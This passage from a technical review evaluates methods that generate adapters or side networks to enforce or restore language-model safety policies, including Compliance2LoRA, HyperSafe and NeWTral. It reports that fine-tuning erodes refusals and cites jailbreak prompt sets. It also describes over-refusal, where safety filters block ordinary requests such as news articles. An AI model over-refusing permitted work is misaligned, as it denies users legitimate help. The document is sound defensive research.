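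| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

In English, FLAS expresses the target a little more strongly than prompting does, but it reduces relevance six times as much. In other languages, it loses more than half of its effect. HyperSteer keeps its effect in other languages, but its loss of relevance more than doubles and its loss of fluency nearly triples. HyperSteer's pattern is more worrying for a safety tool, because someone who checked only for the intended behavior would miss the damage.

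The FLAS results are hard to reconcile with FLAS's win over prompting on AxBench. Some of the difference may come from the setup, because Yang and colleagues used different training data and fixed one strength per method. At the least, FLAS's lead on AxBench isn't robust.

HyperSteer's one clear advantage was that it kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few training examples, while FLAS needed far more to get close to its full performance. Steering of any kind also lets a developer adjust its strength continuously, which a written instruction can't do. But for a provider that just wants a model to follow a stated rule, these results favor writing the rule in the prompt.

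### Narrow targets and general safety

All of these experiments need a target that can be named in advance and a test that can detect it. They measure precision well, and the best results are impressive by that standard, particularly UnHype's on celebrities and nudity. General safety has no such test. NudeNet detects nudity by counting body parts, so it wouldn't flag a picture of a beheading. The editing benchmarks consist of ordinary facts, and a steering target like "legal terminology" has little to do with harm.

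The editing results give little reason to expect that many narrow fixes would add up to general safety. With HiEdit, 8,000 corrections cut Llama-3-8B's score on unrelated CounterFact questions from 89.8% to 45.7%. PropMEND's drop to 17.7% on unfamiliar questions suggests that many fixes wouldn't change the model's answers about what follows from them. Harmful requests also come in far more than 8,000 forms. To protect a model more broadly, a generator would need a broader conditioning input, such as a whole safety policy or a measurement of how fine-tuning has changed the model.

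## Experiments on adapters that follow chosen safety policies

A written safety policy is a much broader conditioning input than a single fact or concept. It covers many kinds of request, including some its writers never thought of, and specifies when a model should refuse, partially answer or help. Providers usually put these rules in the prompt or train them into the model. A generator can instead turn the policy text into an adapter. Compliance2LoRA, from July 2026, does this for eight safety policies at once. Earlier, more general systems turn other kinds of text into adapters, and their results help in judging Compliance2LoRA.

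### Turning text into an adapter

Text-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI, starts with a short description of a task, such as solving math word problems. An existing text encoder turns the description into an embedding. The generator takes this embedding along with two others, which identify a layer of the target model and a type of weight matrix within it. It then outputs the two small LoRA matrices for that position:

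$$(A^{m,l}, B^{m,l}) = h_\phi\big(f(t),\, e_m,\, e_l\big)$$

Here $t$ is the description, $f$ is the text encoder, and $e_m$ and $e_l$ are the embeddings for matrix type $m$ and layer $l$. The program runs every combination of $m$ and $l$ in one batch, so a single forward pass produces the whole adapter. The design is simple, and *LatentSkill* (2026) notes that it doesn't explicitly model how the layers interact.

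The generator is far smaller than its target models. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* describes three versions. The largest has 55 million parameters and outputs $A$ and $B$ together. The middle one has 34 million and uses the same output layer for both, and the smallest has 5 million and outputs one rank at a time.

Charakorn and colleagues trained the generator on 479 tasks, each with a description and 128 worked examples. The target was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then tested it on standard reasoning benchmarks. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* gives these average scores, in percent:

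| Setup | Ten benchmarks | Eight of them |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter, plain prompt | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| No adapter, task description in the prompt | 60.6 | – |
| One fixed adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| A separately trained adapter for each benchmark | – | 75.8 |

Text-to-LoRA beat the description in the prompt by seven points, and the fixed adapter beat the same baseline by nearly six. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the 479 tasks, and only 1.4 points came from fitting the adapter to the description. Without the fixed adapter in the comparison, the generator would have seemed far more useful than it was. On the eight benchmarks, Text-to-LoRA closed about half of the gap between the fixed adapter and the separately trained ones.

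End-to-end training worked better than reconstruction on new tasks, averaging 66.3% compared with 61.8%, according to The Decoder. A generator trained by reconstruction to copy nine finished adapters did match their scores on the tasks those adapters were made for. HyperSteer's developers had found little difference between the two methods for steering vectors.

Accuracy also depended on the description, and fell when Charakorn and colleagues gave the generator one that was vague or didn't match the task. A loosely worded policy might likewise produce a weak safety adapter, and the developer would have to test the adapted model to find out.

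Doc-to-LoRA does the same for documents. It builds on context distillation, in which a model answers questions with a text in its prompt and then trains to give the same answers without the text. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a generator to produce the result of that training directly:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{c,x,y}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

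Here $c$ is the document, $x$ is a question and $y$ is the model's answer when the document is in its context. The generator takes the target model's activations on the document, which can be any length, and converts them into a rank-8 update for each layer. It splits long documents into chunks and stacks the updates. On the SQuAD reading test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the original model's score with the passage in its prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second, while ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds.

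The Doc-to-LoRA paper calls safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", since they otherwise have to stay in context for as long as the model is in use. But its experiments cover facts rather than rules, and a generator that can store facts may not be able to store instructions. In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they applied Doc-to-LoRA's generator, without retraining, to AI agents doing household and shopping tasks in simulated environments. The success rate was close to zero.

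Wen and colleagues retrained the generator to turn criticism into adapters. After each failed attempt, a supervisor model writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The generator converts these notes and the agent's standing instructions into a new adapter, which replaces the previous one, and the agent tries again, for up to ten attempts in total. With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, as both agent and supervisor, the agent succeeded on 92.7% of the household tasks, compared with 78.8% for an established method that puts the supervisor's notes in the prompt. On the shopping tasks, the scores were 49.0% and 30.8%. The adapters also did better on tasks that both methods had failed at first.

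This is fairly good evidence that a small model can follow instructions more reliably from an adapter than from its prompt, at least after the generator has trained on the same kind of instruction. The steering experiments suggested the opposite, but a steering vector is a much cruder change than an adapter. None of the vSFT tasks involved safety.

### How Compliance2LoRA combines policies

Pathmanathan and Huang built Compliance2LoRA for providers whose rules may need to vary with a customer's country, age or use of the model.

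They wrote eight policies, covering harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, criminal behavior, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. Each has an objective and a few rules, and most also describe what the model may do. The violence policy, for example, forbids help with planning an attack but allows an account of historical battles. A ninth policy, called "Benign", lets the model answer requests that are safe under the other eight.

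An existing text encoder turns each policy into an embedding, and its weights stay frozen. Attention layers then combine the embeddings into a single summary. Attention is the standard method by which a language model mixes information from different positions in a text, giving some positions more weight than others. A simplified version with one attention step looks like this:

$$w_i = \frac{m_i \exp(s_i)}{\sum_j m_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

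Here $v_i$ is a transformed version of policy $i$'s embedding, and $s_i$ is a score for how much the summary $z$ should draw on it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the policy is on and 0 if it is off. A policy that is off gets no weight, so its text doesn't affect the summary. Compliance2LoRA takes the summary from the position of the Benign policy, which presumably is always on.

Switching one policy off can affect others. Suppose that only misinformation, privacy, sexual content and Benign are relevant, with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 when every policy is on. If a customer switches privacy off, its weight drops to zero and the other three rise to about 0.33 each. This removes privacy from the summary but also increases the contribution of everything else by two-thirds. The generator has to learn to keep the other policies' effects steady when this happens, and the design doesn't guarantee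 that it will.

A small network turns the summary into a rank-32 adapter for seven weight matrices in each layer of the target model. Every layer gets the same adapter, whereas Text-to-LoRA produces a different update for each layer. Pathmanathan and Huang consider a shared adapter sufficient because of the safety scores they achieved, but they don't compare it with separate adapters for each layer.

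The generator does not take the user's request as input, so a given set of policies always produces the same adapter. A provider can therefore generate each customer's adapter once and store it. With eight policies, there are at most 256 adapters to generate.

This also limits what the experiments can show about whether the generator uses the meaning of the policies. The same nine texts appear in training and in testing, so the generator could treat them as arbitrary labels for eight switches and score just as well. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't test a new policy, or even a reworded one, so the experiments don't show whether a provider could later write a ninth safety policy and feed it in.

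### Training on answers with and without a policy

The training method adapts deliberative alignment, which OpenAI has used for some of its models. A developer puts the safety policies in the prompt, has the model reason about them before answering, and then trains it to produce the same reasoning and answer without the policies in the prompt. This is similar to the context distillation behind Doc-to-LoRA, except that the training examples are about rules.

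Pathmanathan and Huang used STAR-41K, a set of about 41,000 prompts labeled by type of harm. For each prompt, they had the target model write four answers: one with all the policies, one with all except the relevant policy, one with only the relevant policy, and one with no policy. They instructed the model to quote the relevant rules in its reasoning and then decide whether to refuse, give a safe version of the answer, or comply.

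One hypothetical prompt is "Find the home address of the tennis player who lives in my town". When given the privacy policy, the model should refuse and cite the rule against revealing addresses, but without the policy it might try to help.

In the first training stage, the generator receives the mask that matches one of these answers. If the answer came from all the policies except privacy, the mask switches privacy off. The target model gets the generated adapter and only the user's prompt, and the loss is low if it assigns a high probability to that answer:

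$$L = -\log p_{\theta + H_\phi(m)}(r \mid x)$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the answer, including its reasoning. Training on this loss updates only the attention layers and the small network that generates the adapter. It makes three passes through the data.

The second stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO, a common method for training on pairs of answers. It rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one:

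$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_m(r_+ \mid x)}{p_{ref}(r_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_m(r_- \mid x)}{p_{ref}(r_- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_m$ is the model with the adapter for mask $m$, and $p_{ref}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the one from the end of the first stage. The preferred and rejected answers are $r_+$ and $r_-$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$, which Pathmanathan and Huang set to 0.05, controls how readily the model moves away from the reference. For the tennis player's address, the pairs are:

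| Privacy policy | Other policies | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Written with all policies | Written with all except privacy |
| Off | On | Written with all except privacy | Written with all policies |
| On | Off | Written with privacy only | Written with no policy |
| Off | Off | Written with no policy | Written with privacy only |

The first two rows have the same prompt and the same two answers, but the preference is reversed. No fixed adapter can do well on both rows, so the generator can lower its loss only by making the adapter depend on the privacy switch. The last two rows repeat this contrast with the other policies off. The contrast is weaker for requests that the model would refuse anyway, as it often does with violence, because the two answers then differ mainly in their reasoning.

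To check whether both kinds of pair were useful, Pathmanathan and Huang trained versions on each kind alone and measured how safe the answers remained after they switched off the relevant policy. A lower score is better, since a policy that is off shouldn't affect the answer. Using both kinds gave the lowest score in three of four comparisons. On the larger model with STAR-41K prompts, the pairs from the first two rows worked better alone.

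The method greatly reduces data collection. Training uses only 18 of the 256 possible policy masks, those with all policies on, all off, only one on or only one off. The generator has to extrapolate to the other 238.

### Safety rates with every policy on

Pathmanathan and Huang tested two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that its rival DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety classifier, judged the answers to held-out prompts from STAR-41K. The safety rate is the share of answers that it judged safe:

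| Method | Safety rate, 1.5B | Safety rate, 7B | Models needed for $n$ policies | Average tokens per request, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.800 | – | – |
| Policies in the prompt | 0.875 | 0.936 | 1 | 2,082 |
| Deliberative alignment | 0.845 | 0.970 | $2^n$ | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 0.901 | 0.976 | 1 | 577 |

Compliance2LoRA cut the share of unsafe answers from 29.2% to 9.9% on the smaller model and from 20.0% to 2.4% on the larger one. These are big improvements, but a model that already refused nearly all harmful requests would gain less.

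Comparing the generated adapter with deliberative alignment measures the amortization gap, because deliberative alignment trains separately for the same set of policies. The results show no sign of a gap. The generated adapter did better by 5.6 percentage points on the smaller model and 0.6 on the larger, though the second difference is too small to mean much, especially since the paper gives no margins of error. One possible reason for the better results is that the generator learned from four answers to each prompt, which may have taught it more about what each policy requires.

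The comparison with policies in the prompt is much less reliable. Its two scores, 0.875 and 0.936, also appear in another table in the paper, where they belong to a partly trained version of Compliance2LoRA with the relevant policy switched off. Two unrelated experiments are unlikely to produce the same three-digit scores on both models by chance, so somebody probably copied a row into the wrong table. If the error is in the table of safety rates, the paper has no valid score for the prompt and no support for its claim to have matched or beaten the prompt. The vSFT results make the claim plausible for models this small, but they come from household and shopping tasks.

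Even if the scores are right, they conflict with the paper's statement that putting policies in the prompt does worse than training. On the smaller model, putting policies in the prompt scored three points higher than deliberative alignment.

The test prompts also come from the same dataset as the training prompts. More than half of STAR-41K concerns criminal behavior or harassment, while self-harm makes up 3.6% and intellectual property 3.4%, so an overall rate is a poor measure of performance on the rarer subjects. Pathmanathan and Huang report improvements over the original models on a second dataset, DAN, which contains jailbreak prompts that people had posted online. The appendix has a table for the mix of subjects in DAN, but the percentages are missing.

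### How much the generator saves

A request with the policies in the prompt uses 3.6 times as many tokens as one with a generated adapter, but the difference in cost is likely to be well below 3.6 times. Most of the extra 1,505 tokens are probably the policies, and these cost much less than the same number of output tokens because a model can read a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. A provider can also process a fixed policy text once and reuse the stored result for later requests. A long prompt still takes up memory and slows the model down, though.

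A generator can reduce the number of models a provider has to train, but the reduction is easy to overstate. A provider with eight policies would need 256 separately trained models only if its customers wanted every combination. With a handful of standard packages, such as one for schools and one for hospitals, separate training would be manageable. The generator becomes more attractive when customers choose their own combinations, or when some combinations are so rare that they have little training data.

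Pathmanathan and Huang did not test a simpler alternative, which is to train one ordinary adapter on the same answers and list the active policies in the prompt. That would need one model and perhaps twenty extra tokens. Text-to-LoRA's fixed adapter delivered most of the benefit of a generator, even without a line in the prompt identifying the task. Listing the policies might work nearly as well as using a mask, in which case the generator would add little.

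The mask might be safer than an instruction in the prompt, since a user could try to override a prompt instruction by writing another but can't reach a setting that only the provider controls. Without the comparison, nobody knows how much of Compliance2LoRA's performance comes from generating the adapter and how much from the training data.

### Harmless requests and the model's reasoning

The abstract of the Compliance2LoRA paper states that customers can adjust policies "without sacrificing task performance", but the results include no test of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. They also include no set of harmless requests to show whether the adapted models refuse too much. This is a serious omission, since a model that refused everything would earn a perfect safety rate. The Benign policy permits the model to answer safe requests, and in one sample it did write a mild story about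 a city whose residents lacked initiative, but this is only a single example.

Other samples in the appendix suggest that refusals don't always come from the right policy. With all the policies on, the 7B model refused to give intimate details of a famous rapper's treatment for drug addiction. The refusal was defensible, but the model based it on the rules on self-harm and sexual content, when the obvious objection was privacy. In a more serious case, the researchers had switched off the policies on sexual content and privacy, and asked the model to arrange a meeting for sex. Its reasoning went through six of the seven remaining policies and mentioned neither of the two that were off, which is how the mask should work, but it still refused, citing harassment and violence.

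These samples show that the adapter encodes the policies, because the model discussed them in detail without having them in its prompt. They also show why a provider can't assume that each switch affects only its own subject. If a customer turns off the policy on sexual content, perhaps for a sex education service, the model may still refuse and give a stranger reason than before.

The paper identifies the model that judged the reasoning as GPT-5 in the text, GPT-4o in the tables, and GPT-4 in the heading on the judge's instructions. This inconsistency affects the counts of how often the models reasoned about each policy, which are the main evidence that the switches work in combination. The safety rates are unaffected because they come from Llama Guard, but Pathmanathan and Huang report no human check of either judge.

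Compliance2LoRA also takes no information about the target model as input. Each generator learns to adapt one frozen model, and the 1.5B and 7B versions needed separate generators. If a customer fine-tunes the model and weakens its refusals, the generator will produce the same adapter as before.

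## Experiments on restoring refusals lost in fine-tuning

Two generators from 2026 do take the damaged model into account. HyperSafe reads a fine-tuned model's activations and generates a small network that intercepts harmful prompts. NeWTral reads the weights of an adapter that lacks refusals and outputs a repaired copy.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

A model that starts answering harmful requests after fine-tuning may have stopped recognizing them as harmful, or it may still recognize them and answer anyway. A repair that relies on the model's activations is much more likely to work in the second case. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models to find out which is true.

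One of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it gave a plan. When it was instead trained for the same amount on math word problems, it still refused. Nothing in either dataset implies that robbing banks is acceptable.

Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the original model's activations to tell harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked about as well on all of them as on the original, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, however, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened,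 and 87% in the others.

Fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve the recognition of harm but weaken its link to the answer, although the experiment doesn't prove that this weaker link causes the lost refusals. This could help HyperSafe, because a network that reads the activations could detect the remaining signal and act on it.

### How HyperSafe generates a side network

HyperSafe doesn't change the fine-tuned model. It attaches a second, smaller network, which adds 3–4% to the model's size. This side network has 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the main model's. Each layer mixes the output of the side layer before it with a compressed copy of the main model's activations:

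$$h_k^{in} = \mu_k\, W^{down} h_k^{main} + (1-\mu_k)\, h_{k-1}^{side}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions. The side network outputs a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) for the whole prompt. If the score is above 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers exactly as it would without the side network. Ordinary performance can therefore fall only when the side network blocks a harmless prompt, but a harmful prompt that gets past it reaches a model whose damage has not been repaired.

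The generator writes the side network's weights to suit a particular fine-tuned model. To describe that model, Aliev and colleagues run it on 50 calibration prompts from the task it was fine-tuned for, and average its activations at the end of each prompt, layer by layer:

$$a_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h_l(x_i)$$

For LLaMA-3-8B, this gives 32 averaged vectors of 4,096 numbers each, together called a fingerprint. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to any single prompt. With only ten prompts, the fingerprint was too noisy, and the resulting side networks blocked more harmless requests. Using more than 50 prompts brought almost no further improvement.

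The generator splits each average into a direction and a length. For example, the list (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The direction describes what kind of change fine-tuning made, and the length describes how strong it was. An attention network combines the directions from all layers, a small network combines the logarithms of the lengths, and together they form a summary $z$. The generator then writes the weights of each side layer from this summary and from the fingerprint of the matching layer in the main model:

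$$\theta_k = H_k(a_{\phi(k)}, z)$$

Here $\phi(k)$ is the main-model layer that side layer $k$ reads. The modules $H_k$ share most of their parameters, which keeps the generator's total to about 230 million.

To produce training targets, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on one dataset at a time and trained a side network for each result in the ordinary way. The harmless examples were prompts from the task itself, and the harmful ones were about 7,000 prompts from a public collection called BeaverTails. All the side networks started from the same initial weights, to keep them comparable. Its loss has three parts:

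$$L = L_{recon} + 10\,L_{cls} + 5\,L_{func}$$

The first, $L_{recon}$, is the squared difference between the generated weights and the separately trained ones. The other two measure whether the generated side network classifies prompts correctly. $L_{cls}$ uses the calibration prompts that produced the fingerprint, and $L_{func}$ uses a separate set, so that the generator can't do well just by fitting the prompts it has seen.

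The developers tested what $L_{func}$ contributes by training versions of the generator without all or part of it. On four held-out tasks, removing it entirely cut average accuracy from 61.6% to 59.9% and raised the harmful-response rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. Removing only its harmless examples lowered accuracy much further, to 48.9%, presumably because the remaining examples rewarded only blocking prompts. That version also had the lowest harmful-response rate, 0.0%, so choosing a generator on safety alone would have favored it despite its low accuracy.

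### HyperSafe's results

The experiments covered 22 datasets, including reading comprehension, mathematics, code, news classification and general instructions. Aliev and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, each time training the generator on 18 datasets and testing it on the other four. This gave 12 held-out tasks for each of two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They measured harmful responses on BeaverTails prompts kept out of training and on two collections that the generator had never seen, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The table gives averages over the 12 tasks, in percent, with the range across the three prompt collections:

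| Version | LLaMA-3, harmful responses | LLaMA-3, task accuracy | Qwen2, harmful responses | Qwen2, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2–4.0 | 47.7 | 0.6–4.7 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 22.2–23.3 | 69.3 | 18.6–30.8 | 73.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on one safety example | 0.4–2.3 | 54.0 | 0.8–6.6 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with HyperSafe | 0.0–0.1 | 68.5 | 0.0–0.1 | 72.8 |

The worst result for any single task was 0.7%. Further training on one safety example also restored most refusals, but it destroyed much of what some models had learned. HyperSafe avoided this damage. It also produced fewer harmful responses than the original models did, so it puts a stricter filter in front of the models rather than restoring their original refusal behavior.

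The loss of accuracy was uneven across tasks. HyperSafe lowered LLaMA-3's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on ten of the twelve tasks. On AG News, which asks the model to sort news articles by subject, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, it fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. The side network can lower accuracy only by blocking prompts, so it must have refused some ordinary requests. If it was equally likely to block prompts the model would have answered correctly and incorrectly, these losses correspond to refusing roughly 4% of the news articles and 9% of the Dolly instructions. The news articles may have included reports of crimes and wars, which would be easy to mistake for harmful prompts. Qwen2 lost almost no accuracy on either task.

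It is less clear how much the fingerprint helps. Aliev and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, a single fixed side network trained on all 18 datasets and attached to every model. Their other results suggest it might do fairly well. When the generator had no calibration prompts from the task, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points and harmful responses rose only to 0.3%. A side network generated for a LoRA fine-tune also worked on a model fully fine-tuned on the same data. As with Text-to-LoRA, much of the benefit may come from the training data and rather little from tailoring the output to each target.

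#### The comparison with Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 is a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta that developers can place in front of any language model. Aliev and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 had harmful rates of 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails, while HyperSafe had rates of at most 0.1% on LLaMA-3.

The 53.6% figure for Llama Guard 4 is probably the share of prompts it failed to flag, including prompts that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly. It can't be the share of prompts that got harmful answers, which is what HyperSafe's figure measures. Without any filter, the worst of the fine-tuned LLaMA-3 models gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the BeaverTails prompts, and a filter that replaces some answers with refusals can only lower that number. The comparison therefore makes Llama Guard 4 look much worse than it would if both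 figures measured the same thing.

HyperSafe had also been trained on BeaverTails, while Llama Guard 4 uses its own list of hazards and may define harm differently. Even by its own standards, Llama Guard 4 misses a lot. In Meta's internal tests on English answers, it caught 69% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to NVIDIA's model card. HyperSafe may well be better for the models it supports, but showing this would require testing both filters on the same harmless prompts as well as the same harmful ones.

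#### Whether the side network recognizes harm

HyperSafe's tests contain no jailbreaks and no harmless prompts from outside each model's task. The second omission is a particular problem because each side network's harmless training examples come from its model's task. For a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, the harmless examples are science questions and the harmful ones are BeaverTails prompts, so the side network could score perfectly by blocking everything that doesn't look like a science question.

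Classifiers that read activations often learn shortcuts of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers that were at least 98% accurate on prompts like their training data. One for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails prompts, caught only 41.7% of the prompts in AdvBench. Wang and colleagues then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of these prompts. They also flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process".

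HyperSafe doesn't share the first weakness, since it let through almost no harmful requests from AdvBench or HEx-PHI. Whether it shares the second is unknown. Cao and colleagues found that catching more harmful requests can mean flagging more harmless ones. In the original models, a probe that read the activations just before the answer flagged 97–99% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, but also 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. A probe that read the activations at the end of the request flagged 27–51% of the harmful requests and 1–6% of the harmless ones.

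The best evidence for HyperSafe comes from Alpaca and OpenHermes, held-out sets of general instructions on which it lowered LLaMA-3's score by at most 0.3 points. They contain ordinary requests on many subjects, which a side network can't distinguish from harmful ones by format alone, so HyperSafe has probably learned more than how to recognize the task. But the loss on Dolly, another set of this kind, makes it hard to be confident that a medical model with HyperSafe would still help someone write a cover letter.

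### How NeWTral translates an adapter

NeWTral works on the adapter's weights alone and never runs the model it repairs.

To train the hypernetwork to repair adapters, its developers collected ten question-and-answer datasets in each of eight fields: academic subjects, biomedicine, chemistry, finance, law, mathematics, medicine and physics. For each dataset, they trained an unsafe adapter on the data alone and a safe adapter on the same data mixed with safety examples. This produced 80 pairs for each model, of which they used 64 for training and 16 for testing. The underlying models had never been trained to refuse, so any refusals after a repair had to come from the adapter.

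NeWTral contains two networks that translate unsafe weights into safe ones. The cautious translator uses flow matching, a technique that learns a path from one set of data to another. If $w_u$ and $w_s$ are the unsafe and safe versions of one LoRA matrix, written out as lists of numbers, training picks random points on the straight line between them and teaches the network $f$ to point from each one toward the safe version:

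$$x(t) = (1-t)\,w_u + t\,w_s, \qquad \min_f\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f(x(t), t, w_u) - (w_s - w_u) \big\|^2$$

To repair a new adapter, the program starts from the adapter's weights and takes many small steps in the directions that $f$ predicts, much as FLAS does with activations. In total, these steps move the weights only about 23% of the distance between the unsafe and safe versions. The aggressive translator, a plain network trained to minimize squared error, predicts the safe weights all at once and moves the weights 119% of that distance.

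A third network, called the router, blends the two results separately for each matrix:

$$W_c = (1-g)\,W_{cautious} + g\,W_{aggressive}$$

The router chooses $g$, a number between 0 and 1, from six simple facts about the unsafe matrix, such as the spread of its weights and its layer. Training penalizes the blend for moving away from the cautious result and for missing the safe adapter:

$$L = \|W_c - W_{cautious}\|^2 + \|W_c - W_s\|^2$$

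Suppose that for a single weight, the cautious translator gives 2, the aggressive one gives 10, and the safe adapter has 6. The loss is then $(8g)^2 + (8g-4)^2$, which is smallest at $g = 0.25$. The blended weight is 4, halfway between the cautious value and the safe one. The loss therefore favors a compromise between the two, and the average values of $g$ were indeed low, between 0.18 and 0.30 depending on the type of matrix. On Qwen2.5-7B, they had a correlation of 0.85 with the amount of correction each matrix needed, even though the router isn't given the safe adapter when it makes a repair.

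### NeWTral's results, and how a translator can erase expertise

The developers tested NeWTral on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful-response rates below are averages over the models and three automatic judges. "Similarity" measures how closely the adapter's answers to harmless expert questions match those of the unrepaired adapter. The paper bases its claim that NeWTral keeps 88% of an adapter's knowledge on this measure. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of expert questions answered correctly.

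| Adapter | Harmful responses | Similarity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 70% | – | – |
| Cautious translator only | 30% | 95% | −0.5 |
| Aggressive translator only | 13% | 67% | −23.0 |
| NeWTral (both, blended) | 13% | 88% | −3.7 |
| Trained with safety data from the start | 1% | 89% | −2.8 |

NeWTral is best judged against the adapters in the last row, which it is meant to imitate. NeWTral preserves expertise about as well as they do but leaves far more harmful responses. The accuracy figures come from only 160 questions per model, so small differences between them mean little. The repair also worked less well on the two largest models, where 17–29% of harmful prompts still drew harmful responses, depending on the model and the judge, compared with 5–11% for the two Gemma models.

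These results are worse than HyperSafe's, but the tasks differ. HyperSafe starts with a model that could once refuse, and only has to select which prompts to block. NeWTral also has to produce the refusals, and there is no other safeguard if it fails.

Blending helps most when the same knowledge is both harmful and useful. On chemistry, adapters from the cautious translator refused only 40% of harmful prompts and gave substantive answers to questions about synthesis. Blending in the aggressive translator raised refusals to 77%. On legal prompts, the cautious translator's adapters refused only 13% of the time, but their other answers were often irrelevant boilerplate about statutes.

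The aggressive translator on its own shows that a good safety score can be misleading. It matched the blend's 13%, but its adapters lost 23 points of accuracy on average and 43 on Mistral-7B. To see why, NeWTral's developers compared adapters from different fields using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average was 0.03 for unsafe adapters, 0.09 for properly trained safe ones, 0.08 for the cautious translator's outputs and 0.91 for the aggressive translator's. The aggressive translator's outputs therefore pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the field.

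The hypernetwork had learned to turn a law adapter and a physics adapter into nearly identical repaired adapters. Both behaved like a generic assistant, polite and fairly safe, but had lost much of their expertise. This probably happened because minimizing squared error pulls the outputs toward an average, and the average of many safe adapters is apparently still fairly safe. Measuring the rate of harmful responses or checking that answers are fluent can't reveal this problem. The developers found it because they also tested expert knowledge and compared the repaired adapters with one another.

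### Whether one fixed correction would be enough

A generator is worth building only if a simpler repair doesn't work. The best-known simple repair is Safe LoRA, by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. It subtracts an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version (one trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests), and treats the difference, $V$, as a map of where safety lies. If an adapter's update to a layer departs too far from this map, Safe LoRA projects it back:

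$$\Delta W \leftarrow C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

Here $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. The calculation needs no training or data. In the original tests, it kept Llama-2-7B-Chat about as safe after fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples as it was before. *CSULoRA* (2026) also starts from an aligned and an unaligned model, and uses a formula to calculate a corrected adapter. SPLoRA removes the adapter layers that differ most from an aligned reference.

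NeWTral's developers compared all three with their own system on the smaller models:

| Method | Had the underlying model learned to refuse? | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | No | 71% | 54% | 66% |
| SPLoRA | Yes | 54% | 47% | 73% |
| CSULoRA | Yes | 54% | 44% | 68% |
| NeWTral | No | 71% | 10% | 87% |

NeWTral outperforms the other methods by a wide margin, but the test puts Safe LoRA at a disadvantage. Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA to stop an adapter from disturbing an aligned model's refusals, and in this test there were no refusals to protect. The comparison with the other two methods is fairer because they ran on aligned models, as their designs require. NeWTral still had a large advantage from training on 64 pairs of adapters from the same eight fields.

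The developers argue that any single correction must fail because different fields need different corrections. They calculated each field's safety correction on Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting the unsafe adapter from the safe one. The mean cosine similarity between corrections for different fields was 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its own safe version.

A cosine of 0.028 means that the corrections have almost nothing in common as changes to the weights. Suppose that the law adapter and the medical adapter each need a correction of length 1. Applying the law correction to the medical adapter would leave it at a distance of

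$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.028} \approx 1.39$$

from its safe version, which is further away than if nobody had touched it. Even at the best possible strength, the law correction would close less than a thousandth of the gap.

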